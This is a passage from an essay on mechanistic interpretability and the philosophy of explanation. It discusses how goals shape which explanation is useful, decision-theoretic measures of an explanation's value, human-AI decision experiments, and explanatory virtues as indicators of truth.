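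Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, take a similar view of how to divide a network into parts. Sparse autoencoders can find fewer, broader features or more numerous, narrower ones, depending on the experimenter's choices. Williams and colleagues question the assumption that one division is correct, which often leads researchers to treat this variation as a problem. They point out that a neuron's firing in the brain can be a single step in one mechanism and also the result of a smaller mechanism, in which ion channels open and close. Neither level is more real. They would judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

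This is a good argument against insisting on a single level of description, but it doesn't make truth relative. Ion channels open and neurons fire regardless of which a scientist studies. The purposes that Williams and colleagues list also require getting causes right at some level of description. But if a company's purpose is to reassure its customers, a comforting falsehood may be adequate. So adequacy for a purpose needs a limit, just as van Fraassen's relevance relation does.

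### Which cause to mention

Harding and colleagues turn the role of goals into a formal model. A listener asks why something happened and is unsure which of several causal situations, $w$, is the real one. He also has a decision to make, in which each action $a$ has a payoff $R(a,w)$. When he hears an explanation $m$, he rules out every situation in which it would be false and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest. The value he then expects from an action is

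$$V(a \mid m) = \sum_w P(w \mid m)\,R(a,w)$$

He chooses each action with a probability $\pi(a \mid m)$ proportional to $e^{\beta V(a \mid m)}$. The number $\beta$ measures how reliably he picks the action that looks best to him. A good explanation improves his payoff in the real situation compared with hearing nothing:

$$\text{Goodness}(m,w) = \sum_a \big[\pi(a \mid m) - \pi(a)\big]\,R(a,w)$$

(In the full version, the listener also considers why the speaker chose that explanation over others. The figures below leave this out.)

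In their main example, a house with a thatched roof burns down during a drought. Bob lives nearby, also has a thatched roof, and wonders whether to replace it. He asks Alice why the house caught fire. He knows about the thatch and the drought, but he doesn't know which of them causes fires, and he considers four possibilities equally likely. These are his payoffs:

| Bob's choice | Thatch alone causes fires | Drought alone causes fires | Fires need both | Either is enough |
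|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the roof | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep the roof | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

In fact, fires need both a thatched roof and a drought. Alice can truthfully say "because the roof was thatched", which rules out the second possibility, or "because there was a drought", which rules out the first. Each statement rules out one of the four possibilities, so they are equally informative about the cause.

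The two explanations are not equally useful to Bob. Before Alice speaks, the expected value of keeping the roof is $(-1+1-1-1)/4 = -\tfrac{1}{2}$. If she cites the thatch, it falls to $-1$. If she cites the drought, it rises to $(1-1-1)/3 = -\tfrac{1}{3}$. Replacing the roof is worth 0, so if Bob never made mistakes, he would replace it in all three cases and neither explanation would help him. The explanations differ in usefulness only if he sometimes makes mistakes.

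Harding and colleagues also have Bob decide whether to move to an area without droughts. Moving is worth 0. Staying is worth +1 if thatch alone causes fires and −1 otherwise. The table shows his chances of making the right choice in each decision when $\beta = 1$. The last row adds a false statement to their example.

| What Alice says | Chance that Bob replaces the roof | Chance that Bob moves |
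|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62% | 62% |
| Thatch was a cause | 73% | 58% |
| Drought was a cause | 58% | 73% |
| Thatch alone was the cause (false) | 73% | 27% |

Which of the two true explanations is better depends on what Bob is deciding, although the cause of the fire stays the same. A true explanation can even be worse than no explanation. Hearing about the drought makes Bob less likely to replace his roof, because it leaves open the possibility that thatch is harmless.

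The false statement is as useful as the best true one when Bob is thinking about his roof, but disastrous when he is thinking about moving. The formula for goodness counts only payoffs, so it can't distinguish the two statements using the roof decision alone. In the model, truth comes from the meaning of "because". A "because" statement is true only if the factor it cites was a cause, regardless of Bob's plans.

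Alice is doing more than telling Bob what to do. Suppose she doesn't know whether he wants to protect his house or burn it down for the insurance. She should mention the thatch either way, because both plans depend on whether thatch causes fires.

Speakers often don't know their listener's plans. For these cases, Harding and colleagues assume the listener wants to control the outcome, and they score each factor by how often changing it would change the result. Suppose 10% of houses have thatch, 60% of summers have a drought, and the two are independent. If a fire needs both, changing the roof changes the result in 60% of cases and changing the weather does so in 10%, so Alice should cite the thatch. If either is enough, the figures are 40% and 90%, so she should cite the drought. This agrees with experiments in which people tended to cite the unusual cause when an event needed both causes,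 and the usual one when either was enough.

The model is a limited guide to interpretability because Alice knows exactly what causes fires and Bob already knows all the factors that might matter. Researchers who study a neural network rarely know exactly what causes its behavior, and the features they report are often new to their readers. The model can help them choose which findings to pass on, but they have to establish those findings first.

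### What changes with the interpreter

An interpreter's goals can change which question they ask, how much detail they need, which of several real causes is worth mentioning, and how much evidence they want before acting, but not whether the Texas features helped produce "Austin" or whether an explanation matches a model in 80% of cases.

Usefulness depends on a goal, but it isn't a matter of opinion. Hearing about the drought makes Bob less likely to replace his roof, even if Alice is sure the news will help him.

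Van Fraassen, who was not a realist, also kept usefulness apart from truth. In *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology*, an earlier chapter of his book, he writes that our interests can give us reasons to use a theory but can't rationally guide what we believe. Caring more about one sort of question gives us no reason to think that a theory that answers more of those questions is more likely to be true.

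So the company and the hospital can't both be right about the scanner if they mean the same model, the same patients and the same degree of reliance. They could still reasonably divide the model into different features, and it remains unclear how much the model limits that choice.

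## How can the usefulness of an explanation be measured?

Interpretability researchers were slow to measure how useful explanations are. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that evaluations in the field mostly relied on a sense of "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed three levels of evaluation instead.

In the most demanding kind of evaluation, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call application-grounded, real people use an explanation to do a real task. If the explanation is supposed to help doctors diagnose a disease, researchers give it to doctors and count the correct diagnoses. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that explanations written by people are an important baseline. But doctors' time is expensive, so a human-grounded evaluation uses ordinary people and a simpler task. Participants might choose the better of two explanations,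 predict the model's output from an input and an explanation, or say what would have to change for the model to give a different output.

A functionally grounded evaluation measures an explanation's quality without involving people, using a formal property such as the number of features in the explanation as a proxy. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this method most appropriate once experiments on people had shown that the property matters.

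The cheaper levels are only informative if they predict results at the expensive one. To find out when they do, Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested filling in a huge grid, with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns and people's performance in each cell. They admitted that this would be costly. (Researchers still disagree about how far to trust such stand-ins.)

Even the best of these evaluations doesn't measure how much improvement was possible. For example, an explanation that raises doctors' accuracy by 2 percentage points is excellent if it could have raised it by at most 3, but poor if it could have raised it by 30.

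### The value of a signal

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) uses decision theory to work out how much a decision could improve. It describes a decision by its possible actions, the possible states of the world, the utility $u(a,s)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the prior probability of each state. Anything the decision-maker sees before acting is a signal, such as a scan, a model's prediction or an explanation of that prediction.

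They then imagine an ideal agent who knows how often each signal goes with each state, updates probabilities correctly and always picks the action with the highest expected utility. Without a signal, and with a signal $V$, this agent can expect to score

$$R_\varnothing = \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,s)] \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_V = \mathbb{E}_v\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,s)\mid v]\Big]$$

The value of information is the difference, $R_V - R_\varnothing$.

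The main example is a doctor deciding whether to do a biopsy. A biopsy has a value of 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Skipping the biopsy has a fixed value, $\epsilon$, in both cases. Let's say half the patients have the disease, and a scan is correct for 80% of patients with the disease and 80% of those without it.

If $\epsilon$ is 0.5, both actions are worth 0.5 without the scan, so $R_\varnothing = 0.5$. Half of the scans come back positive. After a positive scan the probability of disease is 0.8, so the doctor does the biopsy and expects 0.8. After a negative scan a biopsy is worth only 0.2, so the doctor skips it and gets 0.5. The expected score with the scan is

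$$R_V = 0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.65$$

and the scan is worth 0.15.

If $\epsilon$ is 0.9, a biopsy is worth less than skipping it, even after a positive scan. An ideal doctor would skip the biopsy for every patient, with or without the scan, so the scan is worth nothing even though it is as accurate as before.

A signal has value for an ideal agent only if it can change what the agent does. This scan can change the doctor's decision only when $\epsilon$ is between 0.2 and 0.8, and it is most valuable at 0.5, where the doctor would be undecided without it.

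The payoffs are cruder than those a real doctor faces. Guo and colleagues give a skipped biopsy the same payoff whether the patient is ill or healthy, reasoning that nobody observes the disease without a biopsy. But a missed disease harms the patient even if nobody observes it. A hospital could, and probably should, enter a lower payoff for skipping an ill patient's biopsy.

Estimating these values from real data is harder because no two chest X-rays are identical, so an agent could appear perfect by memorising the outcome for each X-ray in a database. Guo and colleagues address this by grouping similar cases and checking that the agent does about as well on cases held back from it. In a hospital database, with heart dysfunction as the disease and $\epsilon$ at 0.5, they estimated the value of the patients' data at about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the score without them.

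### When one signal is better for every goal

The hospital may not know $\epsilon$, or its doctors may disagree about it. A way to rank signals that holds whatever the payoffs would then help. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) studied such a definition, which he took from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. Under this definition, signal A is more informative than signal B if, in every decision problem, someone with A can achieve any result that someone with B could.

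This does sometimes happen. Take the scan that is right 80% of the time, roll a die, and reverse the scan's answer whenever the die shows a six. The new answer is right in

$$\tfrac{5}{6}\times 0.8 + \tfrac{1}{6}\times 0.2 = 0.7$$

of cases. Anyone who has the scan and a die can produce this 70% signal for themselves, so the scan must be at least as good for every purpose. Theorists call the degraded signal a "garbling" of the original. Blackwell proved that, when there are two possible states, the converse is also true: if A is at least as good as B in every decision, then B is a garbling of A. Later work extended this to more states.

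The table shows the value to an ideal doctor of the scan and of a blood test that never misses the disease but comes back positive for half of healthy patients.

| Payoff for skipping the biopsy ($\epsilon$) | Value of the scan | Value of the blood test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.125 |
| 0.7 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The blood test is better when $\epsilon$ is 0.2, because a negative result makes it safe to skip a biopsy the doctor would otherwise do. The scan is better when $\epsilon$ is 0.7, because only a positive scan makes the disease likely enough to justify a biopsy. Neither test is a garbling of the other, so Blackwell's ordering doesn't rank them.

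Blackwell (1953) points out in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* that, with two states, the comparison can be made using two kinds of error, here false alarms and missed cases. To replace the blood test in every decision, the scan would have to miss nobody while raising false alarms for no more than half of healthy patients. But a doctor who relies on the scan can avoid missing anyone only by treating every patient as positive. The blood test can't replace the scan either. To get its false alarms down to the scan's 20%, the doctor would have to ignore 60% of its positive results at random, and would then miss 60% of patients with the disease.

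The ordering ranks two signals only under what Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2019) call a "demanding condition" in *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again*. They study relaxing it by comparing many independent observations of each signal, because some pairs that are unranked after one observation become ranked after enough of them. This might help an auditor who can sample a model's behaviour thousands of times, but not a doctor with one patient.

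Many pairs of explanations are probably unranked too. A heatmap of the important words in a text and a list of similar texts leave out different things, and usually nobody could work out either one from the other. If two explanations are unranked, each is better than the other for some decision, so an interpreter needs a goal to choose between them. This is a precise version of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's claim that explanations are value-laden. It also limits the claim, since an ideal agent doesn't need to know the goal when one explanation is a garbling of the other.

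Guo and colleagues show how to check the ordering without going through every possible decision. When there are two states, it is enough to compare the signals at every belief threshold where someone might switch from one action to the other. In the biopsy example, that threshold is $\epsilon$. They also suggest scoring a signal by its lowest value over all thresholds, but this is too harsh to be very useful. The scan never moves the doctor's belief below 0.2 or above 0.8, so its lowest value is zero, as it would be for any scan that always leaves some doubt.

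Blackwell's ordering puts the complete record of a network's arithmetic at the top, even though almost nobody can use it. This is because anyone with unlimited time could compute every explanation of the network's answer from that record, if they also knew how the explanations were made.

### Why an ideal reasoner needs no explanation

Guo and colleagues prove a stronger result. Suppose an explanation $z$ is a function of the input $x$ and the model's prediction $\hat{y}$. An ideal agent who has $x$ and $\hat{y}$ can already work out $z$, so being given it can't change the probability of any state:

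$$p(s \mid x, \hat{y}, z) = p(s \mid x, \hat{y})$$

With the same beliefs, the agent chooses the same action and gets the same score. Therefore

$$R_{X \cup \hat{Y} \cup Z} = R_{X \cup \hat{Y}}$$

The explanation is worth nothing to this agent. The prediction is also worth nothing if the agent already has all the model's inputs, because the prediction is a function of those inputs.

This result is about an ideal agent who knows exactly how likely the disease is for every possible X-ray and so doesn't need an AI model. No real doctor is like that, so the result doesn't prove that explanations are useless. As Guo and colleagues say, anyone who offers people explanations is assuming that people fall short of this ideal.

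They describe two ways a person can fall short. The person may take in only a noisy version of the evidence, like a radiologist who overlooks a faint shadow until a heatmap draws attention to it. Or the person may have the right beliefs and still sometimes choose badly, as Bob did about his thatched roof. An explanation might help either person judge whether a prediction is correct. But it can't help someone who doesn't know how X-rays, predictions and disease are related, unless it directly gives information such as the probability that the prediction is right.

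The proof requires the explanation to be a function of only the input and the prediction. Many explanations in mechanistic interpretability describe activations, which also depend on the network's weights, $w$. The result still holds if the agent knows the weights, because the agent can then work out the explanation. If the agent doesn't know them, the explanation may provide new information, and whether that information is useful depends on what the agent is deciding.

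A doctor's decision is about the patient. The ideal agent already knows how likely the disease is given everything in $x$, and the weights of a network have no effect on whether someone is ill. So the result still holds, even if the explanation reveals every weight. (It would not hold for a real doctor, who could learn a lot about disease from a well-trained network.)

The result fails when the decision is about the network itself, as an auditor's may be. Suppose an auditor has to say which of two networks produced a harmless sentence, and only one of them was trained on toxic comments. Each network is equally likely to have been used, and both would have produced the same sentence from the same input, so the input and output give the auditor only a 50% chance of being right. Now suppose an explanation shows that a feature for insults was active, and that only the network trained on toxic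 comments has this feature. The auditor can then be right every time, so the explanation is worth 0.5, even to an ideal agent.

The proof fails in this case because $x$ and $\hat{y}$ no longer determine $z$. The explanation differs between the two networks, and the auditor wants to know which network was used. The result therefore applies to explanations that help people make decisions about the world, but not to those that help people learn about a model they can't fully inspect.

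### Three measures of value

Guo and colleagues propose three measures, which researchers can take in turn.

The theoretical value is $R_X - R_\varnothing$, the amount an ideal agent gains from the features of each case. The formula doesn't include the explanation, so this value depends only on the task. If it is close to zero, there is little for an explanation to help with, and researchers can skip the experiment. They can also calculate $R_Z - R_\varnothing$, the information about the state that the explanation carries on its own.

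The human-complementary value accounts for what people already know. Researchers collect the decisions $A^H$ that people make without the explanation, and show them to the ideal agent in place of the features. The measure is $R_X - R_{A^H}$, the part of the available value that people's own judgement doesn't supply.

The behavioural value of an explanation is the change in people's average score when they get it. Researchers usually measure it by giving the explanation to a random half of the participants. Both halves see the model's prediction, so the difference between their average scores is due to the explanation.

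In the biopsy example, suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.5 and doctors who look at the scan themselves reach the right answer for only 70% of patients, because they sometimes misread it.

| Ideal agent's information | Expected score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| The doctors' decisions | 0.60 |
| The scan | 0.65 |

The theoretical value is 0.15 and the human-complementary value is 0.05. If an explanation raised the doctors' own average score from 0.60 to 0.63, its behavioural value would be 0.03. That is 60% of the 0.05 the doctors were missing, though only 20% of the theoretical value.

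The human-complementary value measures the information in people's decisions, not how good the decisions are. A doctor who was wrong about every patient would count as perfectly informed, because the ideal agent could reverse each decision. So people may still have something to gain when the value is low, because they may have the information but use it badly.

Doctors may also know things that the model doesn't, for instance from talking to the patient. Guo and colleagues test for this by checking whether the ideal agent does better with both the model's inputs and the doctors' decisions than with the inputs alone. If it does, the ceiling has to be calculated from both.

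### Spotting fake hotel reviews

Guo and colleagues applied their measures to two earlier experiments. In one, Lai and Tan paid online workers to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake (*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, 2018). In each version of the experiment, 80 workers judged 20 reviews each. A simple model got 87% of the reviews right. The workers got 51.1% right on their own, about what random guessing would give, and 61.9% when they saw the model's answer.

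Guo and colleagues estimated that heatmaps highlighting the model's most important words raised accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% interval 7 to 13). Showing two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake, raised it by 8 points (4 to 11). Heatmaps that highlighted random words raised it by 7 points (3 to 10).

The random heatmaps had nothing to do with how the model worked, yet they achieved most of what the real ones did. The likely reason is that the model was far better at the task than the workers were, so anything that persuaded them to agree with it more often would raise their scores. Lai and Tan found that workers followed the model's answer 78.7% of the time with real heatmaps and 73.4% with random ones. Someone who followed it 78.7% of the time with no idea when it was wrong would score

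$$0.787 \times 0.87 + 0.213 \times 0.13 \approx 0.712$$

Workers who saw real heatmaps scored 72.5%. Workers who saw no explanation but were told that the model was about 87% accurate scored 74.6%, and workers who always agreed with the model would have scored 87%. Almost all of the heatmap group's success could therefore have come from agreeing with the model more often, rather than from knowing when to agree.

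Workers still trusted the real heatmaps more than the random ones, and the difference was statistically significant. But the experiment is weak evidence that the heatmaps helped anyone understand the model. The behavioural value shows that an explanation improved decisions, but not how. A random heatmap would stop helping as soon as the model became less accurate than its users.

### Judging book and beer reviews

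The other experiment comes close to testing this. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) asked online workers whether reviews of books or beers were positive or negative. They chose 50 reviews of each kind on which their model was 84% accurate, about as accurate as the workers, so that nobody could do very well by simply agreeing with it. Each condition had about 100 workers. Even those who got no explanation saw the model's answer and confidence.

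Seeing the model's answer and confidence raised the workers' accuracy on beer reviews from 82% to 89%, above the model's own 84%. The explanations added almost nothing. The table gives Guo and colleagues' estimates of the change in accuracy from each kind of explanation, with 95% intervals.

| Explanation | Book reviews | Beer reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights for the model's answer | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.02) | −0.01 (−0.02 to 0.00) |
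| Highlights for both answers | 0.00 (−0.01 to 0.01) | −0.02 (−0.03 to −0.01) |
| Highlights for both answers only when the model is unsure | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.02) | −0.01 (−0.02 to 0.00) |
| The same, with highlights chosen by a researcher | 0.00 (−0.01 to 0.01) | 0.00 (−0.01 to 0.01) |

Bansal and colleagues found that, on beer reviews, highlighting the text that supported the model's answer improved people's decisions when the model was right and worsened them when it was wrong. With a model that is right 84% of the time, a loss of about 5 points on its mistakes cancels a gain of 1 point on everything else. But on book reviews, the same kind of highlighting improved accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong, perhaps because most people could spot its mistakes there.

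Guo and colleagues say their framework would have predicted the disappointing results before the experiment, because most of the explanations contained almost no information that the workers' own decisions lacked. But in the fake-review task, the workers' unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of the available value, and the real explanations contained much of what was missing.

This is a sensible account of why the two experiments differed, but Guo and colleagues gave it after the results were known. It also fits poorly with their own theory, in which an explanation can help people use information they already have. An explanation that carries little information of its own might still do that. The random heatmaps carried hardly any and improved accuracy by 7 points. So a low score on this measure is a reason to expect little benefit from an explanation, but it doesn't reliably predict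 the result. A better test would calculate the values for several new tasks before running the experiments.

### Auditing a network for toxic training data

Guo and colleagues also tried their method on sparse autoencoders. They trained one small language model on toxic comments and another on non-toxic comments. For each test text, they picked one of the two models at random and had it write a continuation. The task was to tell which model had written the continuation. The explanation described the one to five most important features that a sparse autoencoder had found.

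No people took part. The language model Qwen3-14B acted as the judge, and it had also written the descriptions of the features.

| Features shown | Change in the judge's accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.03 to 0.05 |

Adding features beyond the first three did not make the explanations more useful to an ideal agent, since those three already supplied nearly all of the estimated available value. The judge's performance kept improving up to five features. This makes sense if the extra features mostly repeated information from the first three, because repetition can help a weaker agent but not an ideal one.

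Guo and colleagues conclude that the judge failed to extract much of the information in the explanations, and they suggest training as a remedy. However, the ideal agent had learned from data which features went with which model, while the judge had only the descriptions and a general instruction to decide whether the model was toxic or harmful. The judge may have reasoned well from much less information. A person who had seen a few dozen solved cases might do far better, but an experiment with a language model as the judge can't show whether they would.

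The ceiling reported for this experiment also doesn't match its definition. The researchers assigned the texts at random, so a text on its own gives no clue about which model continued it, and the theoretical value $R_X - R_\varnothing$ should be zero. They report a positive value, apparently because their procedure sorts cases by explanation and output before grouping them by text, so the value attributed to the text includes the value of the explanation. The figure still makes sense as a ceiling for someone who has the text, the output and the explanation. But the mismatch shows that the formula, which was designed for decisions about patients, can't be applied unchanged to decisions about models.

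### Do explanations help on average?

Guo and colleagues argue that explanations often disappoint, citing a meta-analysis of "370 studies" that they say found that explanations did not significantly improve decisions. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the meta-analysis they cite, covers 106 experiments from 74 papers. The 370 are effect sizes, and an experiment with several conditions can supply more than one.

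Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, people with AI help did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (95% interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39). Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers might put less effort into studying explanations and more into how people and AI divide up the work.

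That advice goes further than the evidence. A statistically non-significant result doesn't show that explanations have no effect, and the average covers very different tasks, so explanations might help in some and do harm in others. Vaccaro and colleagues suspected that the effect depends on factors such as the type of AI, but they had too few experiments to check.

In their newer analysis, *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to collect 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, all on generative AI. Unlike in their earlier analysis, people gained more from AI help in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). The results could differ because the AI was newer, or just because the newer analysis had five times as many effect sizes.

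It could also have little to do with explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues call this part of the analysis exploratory because experiments with explanations may differ from the others in many ways. They also didn't correct for the number of factors they tested. The gain is measured against people working alone, and random heatmaps would also have shown a gain over that baseline. Neither meta-analysis estimates how well an ideal agent could have done in each task, so neither can distinguish failed explanations from tasks with little room for improvement.

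## Which properties of an explanation are signs that it is true?

Random heatmaps helped people spot fake hotel reviews, so an explanation can improve decisions without being true of the model. Nobody can compare an explanation directly with the ur-explanation, so people who want a true explanation have to choose by properties they can check, such as how well it fits the data or how simple it is.

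Philosophers call this kind of reasoning inference to the best explanation. A detective infers that Moriarty committed a crime because his guilt would explain the fingerprints and bloodstains better than anyone else's, even though the evidence doesn't prove it. Lipton (2000), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, points out that "best" could mean two things.

### Lovely explanations and likely ones

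Lipton calls the explanation that is most probably correct the "likeliest", and the one that would give the most understanding if it were correct the "loveliest". The two can differ. For example, opium almost certainly puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power, but this tells us hardly anything. The claim that a model answered "Austin" because it tends to name capitals when the sentence calls for one is just as likely to be true, and just as unhelpful.

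Lipton argues that scientists use an explanation's loveliness as a guide to its likeliness. They look for explanations that cover many phenomena, make precise claims, describe a mechanism, unify things that seemed unrelated or simplify our picture of the world, and they judge these explanations more likely to be correct. The advice to infer the best explanation would be almost empty if "best" only meant "likeliest". Lipton compares it to saying that great chefs prepare the tastiest meals, which is no use to anyone who wants to cook like them.

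Lipton thinks this describes science well. Scientists tend to regard hypotheses with these properties as better supported, and it would be a strange coincidence if the properties played no part in their judgement. But even if all scientists use loveliness as a guide, they might be wrong to do so. Lipton asks why ours should be "the loveliest of all possible worlds" and doesn't claim to have an answer. He argues in defence that David Hume's argument against induction makes the success of any other method just as mysterious. This is a fair reply to someone who doubts all of science, but it doesn't much help a researcher who has two accounts of the same circuit and wants to know whether the neater one is more likely to be true.

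### Two coins

Ayonrinde and Jaburi reserve the term "explanatory virtue" for a property that reliably indicates truth, and use "explanatory value" for a property that researchers prize in practice. Their Explanatory Virtues Framework collects virtues from four traditions in the philosophy of science, with formulas for most of them so that different researchers can calculate them the same way.

The Bayesian tradition treats degrees of belief as probabilities. Let $x$ be the data that someone had when they came up with explanation $E$, and let $B$ be their background knowledge. Then

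$$\text{Accuracy}(E) = P(x \mid E), \qquad \text{Prior}(E) = P(E \mid B), \qquad \text{Precision}(E) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log P(x \mid E)\big]$$

Accuracy is the probability that the explanation gives to the data, and the prior is how probable the explanation was before anyone saw them. Precision measures how narrow its predictions are. "Dropped objects accelerate at 9.8 metres per second squared" is more precise than "dropped objects fall", because it rules out more. (The average in the formula has to run over the data we would expect if $E$ were true. If it ran over the real data, precision would just be average accuracy.)

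Ayonrinde and Jaburi then separate how well an explanation predicts each observation on its own from how well it connects them. They call the second part co-explanation:

$$\text{Co-explanation}(E) = \log \frac{P(x \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i \mid E)}$$

Unification is the average of the same quantity over the data we would expect if $E$ were true, so we can calculate it before seeing any data.

Suppose someone tosses two coins and both land heads. One explanation is that the coins are fair but always match. It gives two heads a probability of 0.5. It also gives each coin a 0.5 probability of heads, and multiplying these gives 0.25. Its co-explanation is therefore $\log_2(0.5/0.25) = 1$ bit. Its unification is also 1 bit, because two tails would have given the same figure. The table compares this explanation with two others.

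| Explanation | Probability of two heads | Log accuracy (bits) | Part from each coin alone | Co-explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two fair, unrelated coins | 0.25 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Two fair coins that always match | 0.5 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| Two double-headed coins | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The double-headed coins have no co-explanation at all, yet they predict the result best. To see which number matters, we can write Bayes' theorem for two competing explanations:

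$$\log\frac{P(E_1 \mid x)}{P(E_2 \mid x)} = \log\frac{P(x \mid E_1)}{P(x \mid E_2)} + \log\frac{P(E_1)}{P(E_2)}$$

The formula contains only accuracy and the priors. Co-explanation is one part of log accuracy, so scoring an explanation for both co-explanation and accuracy would count the same evidence twice.

An explanation can also have high co-explanation and a very low prior. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite Wojtowicz and DeDeo's observation that conspiracy theories are unusually good at connecting scattered facts. The hypothesis that two coins always match similarly connects their results. If the odds against it were 1,000 to 1 at the start, one pair of heads would cut them to 500 to 1, and ten matching pairs in a row would make it about as likely as the hypothesis that the coins are ordinary.

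Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, including Ayonrinde, use a much shorter list in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026). They break the quality of an explanation down into faithfulness and complexity.

### New predictions, spare parts and laws

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn listed five criteria for choosing a theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat scope as unification, and an explanation is consistent if it doesn't contradict itself. Simplicity has several measures, which can rank explanations differently. Fruitfulness is the probability that the explanation gives to data $x'$ that nobody had when they devised it:

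$$\text{Fruitfulness}(E) = P(x' \mid E)$$

Einstein's theory of general relativity was fruitful in this sense, because it predicted how far the sun would bend starlight before astronomers measured the effect in 1919. Bayes' theorem gives such a prediction no extra weight, since old and new data enter the calculation in the same way. But people can adjust an explanation until it fits the data they have. If a researcher tries a hundred circuits and keeps the one that best matches the model on a set of inputs, a good match on fresh inputs is much stronger evidence for that circuit than its match on the original ones.

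Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw on the philosopher Karl Popper and the physicist David Deutsch in saying that an explanation should be falsifiable and hard to vary. In one Greek myth, winter comes when Persephone visits Hades and her mother, Demeter, is sad. This explanation is falsifiable because it implies that winter comes everywhere at once, which is false. But it is easy to vary, because the story would explain winter just as well with a different goddess or a different reason for her sadness. The modern explanation is hard to vary, because replacing the tilt of the Earth's axis with something else would lose the prediction that Australia has winter while Greece has summer.

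Ayonrinde and Jaburi make the idea exact with a score that rewards accuracy and penalises complexity, $k(E)$:

$$hv(E) = \log P(x \mid E) - k(E)$$

An explanation is hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of this score, so that no small edit improves it. Imagine that a circuit correctly predicts a model's answers about state capitals except for Georgia, and a researcher adds an exception. If the exception raises the log accuracy by 3 bits but takes 10 bits to state, the score falls by 7 and the patch isn't worth having. (The patch might still be reasonable if there was independent support for it. Georgia is also a country, so we could have expected trouble there.)

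Under this definition, the Demeter myth could count as hard to vary unless equally good edits disqualify an explanation, because replacing Demeter with another goddess leaves the myth's score about the same. An explanation that is a local maximum may also score higher than everything similar to it but lower than something completely different.

Bayes' theorem connects the score to probability. If an explanation with complexity $k$ has a prior probability proportional to $2^{-k}$, then its score, in bits, is the logarithm of the product of its accuracy and its prior, plus a constant. Hard-to-vary explanations are then more probable than their neighbours, but this assumes that simple explanations are more probable to begin with.

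The last tradition is nomological, or law-based. It goes back to Hempel and Oppenheim, who held that a scientific explanation deduces an event from premises that include a general law. A law has to be more than a coincidence, so "all gases expand when heated under constant pressure" qualifies, but "all members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald" doesn't, even if it is true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count containing a law as a virtue of an explanation, though not a requirement, and they give no formula for it. Presumably an explanation that uses a law gains support from all the other cases in which the law has held.

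Interpretability research has found few laws so far. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as still largely qualitative and more reliant on human judgement than on simple governing laws. Ayonrinde and Jaburi wonder whether cataloguing a model's features differs much from naming every species of beetle without learning how any of them evolved.

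### How four methods score

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the framework to rate four methods: clustering, sparse autoencoders, circuits, and compact proofs. Clustering sorts inputs or activations into groups and uses the model's behaviour on a typical member as a guide to the whole group. Compact proofs grade an explanation by turning it into a guarantee about the model. The table gives the ratings for two of the virtues, along with a weakness of each method that Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss.

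| Method | Causal steps | General laws | A weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | Poor | Poor | Outliers may spoil its predictions |
| Sparse autoencoders | Moderate | Poor | Some features barely affect the output |
| Circuits | Good | Poor | Researchers study each circuit separately |
| Compact proofs | Good | Moderate | Nobody knows how to scale them to much larger models |

"Evaluating Explanations" concludes that interpretability methods generally aim for accuracy but often neglect simplicity, unification, co-explanation and general laws. Compact proofs do best overall, partly because they reward accuracy and simplicity directly. The comparison is slightly unfair, though, because compact proofs evaluate explanations that other methods have produced.

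The ratings are Ayonrinde and Jaburi's own judgements, made with a three-level rubric. For fruitfulness, a method gets the top mark if it rewards correct predictions on deliberately difficult new data, the middle mark if the new data resemble the old, and the bottom mark if it tests only on data already used. Some other entries, such as whether a method "partially considers" simplicity, leave more room for opinion. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say the rubric makes their ratings reproducible, which a second team could test by scoring the same methods independently.

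A high rating means that a method takes a virtue into account, not that its explanations are usually true. Taking a virtue into account is good evidence of truth only if the virtue itself is.

### Do the virtues track truth?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they hope readers will agree that the virtues indicate truth, but they don't try to establish it. For a detailed discussion, they refer to the philosopher Samuel Schindler's book *Theoretical Virtues in Science*. So researchers can use the framework to decide which explanations to prefer if the virtues do indicate truth.

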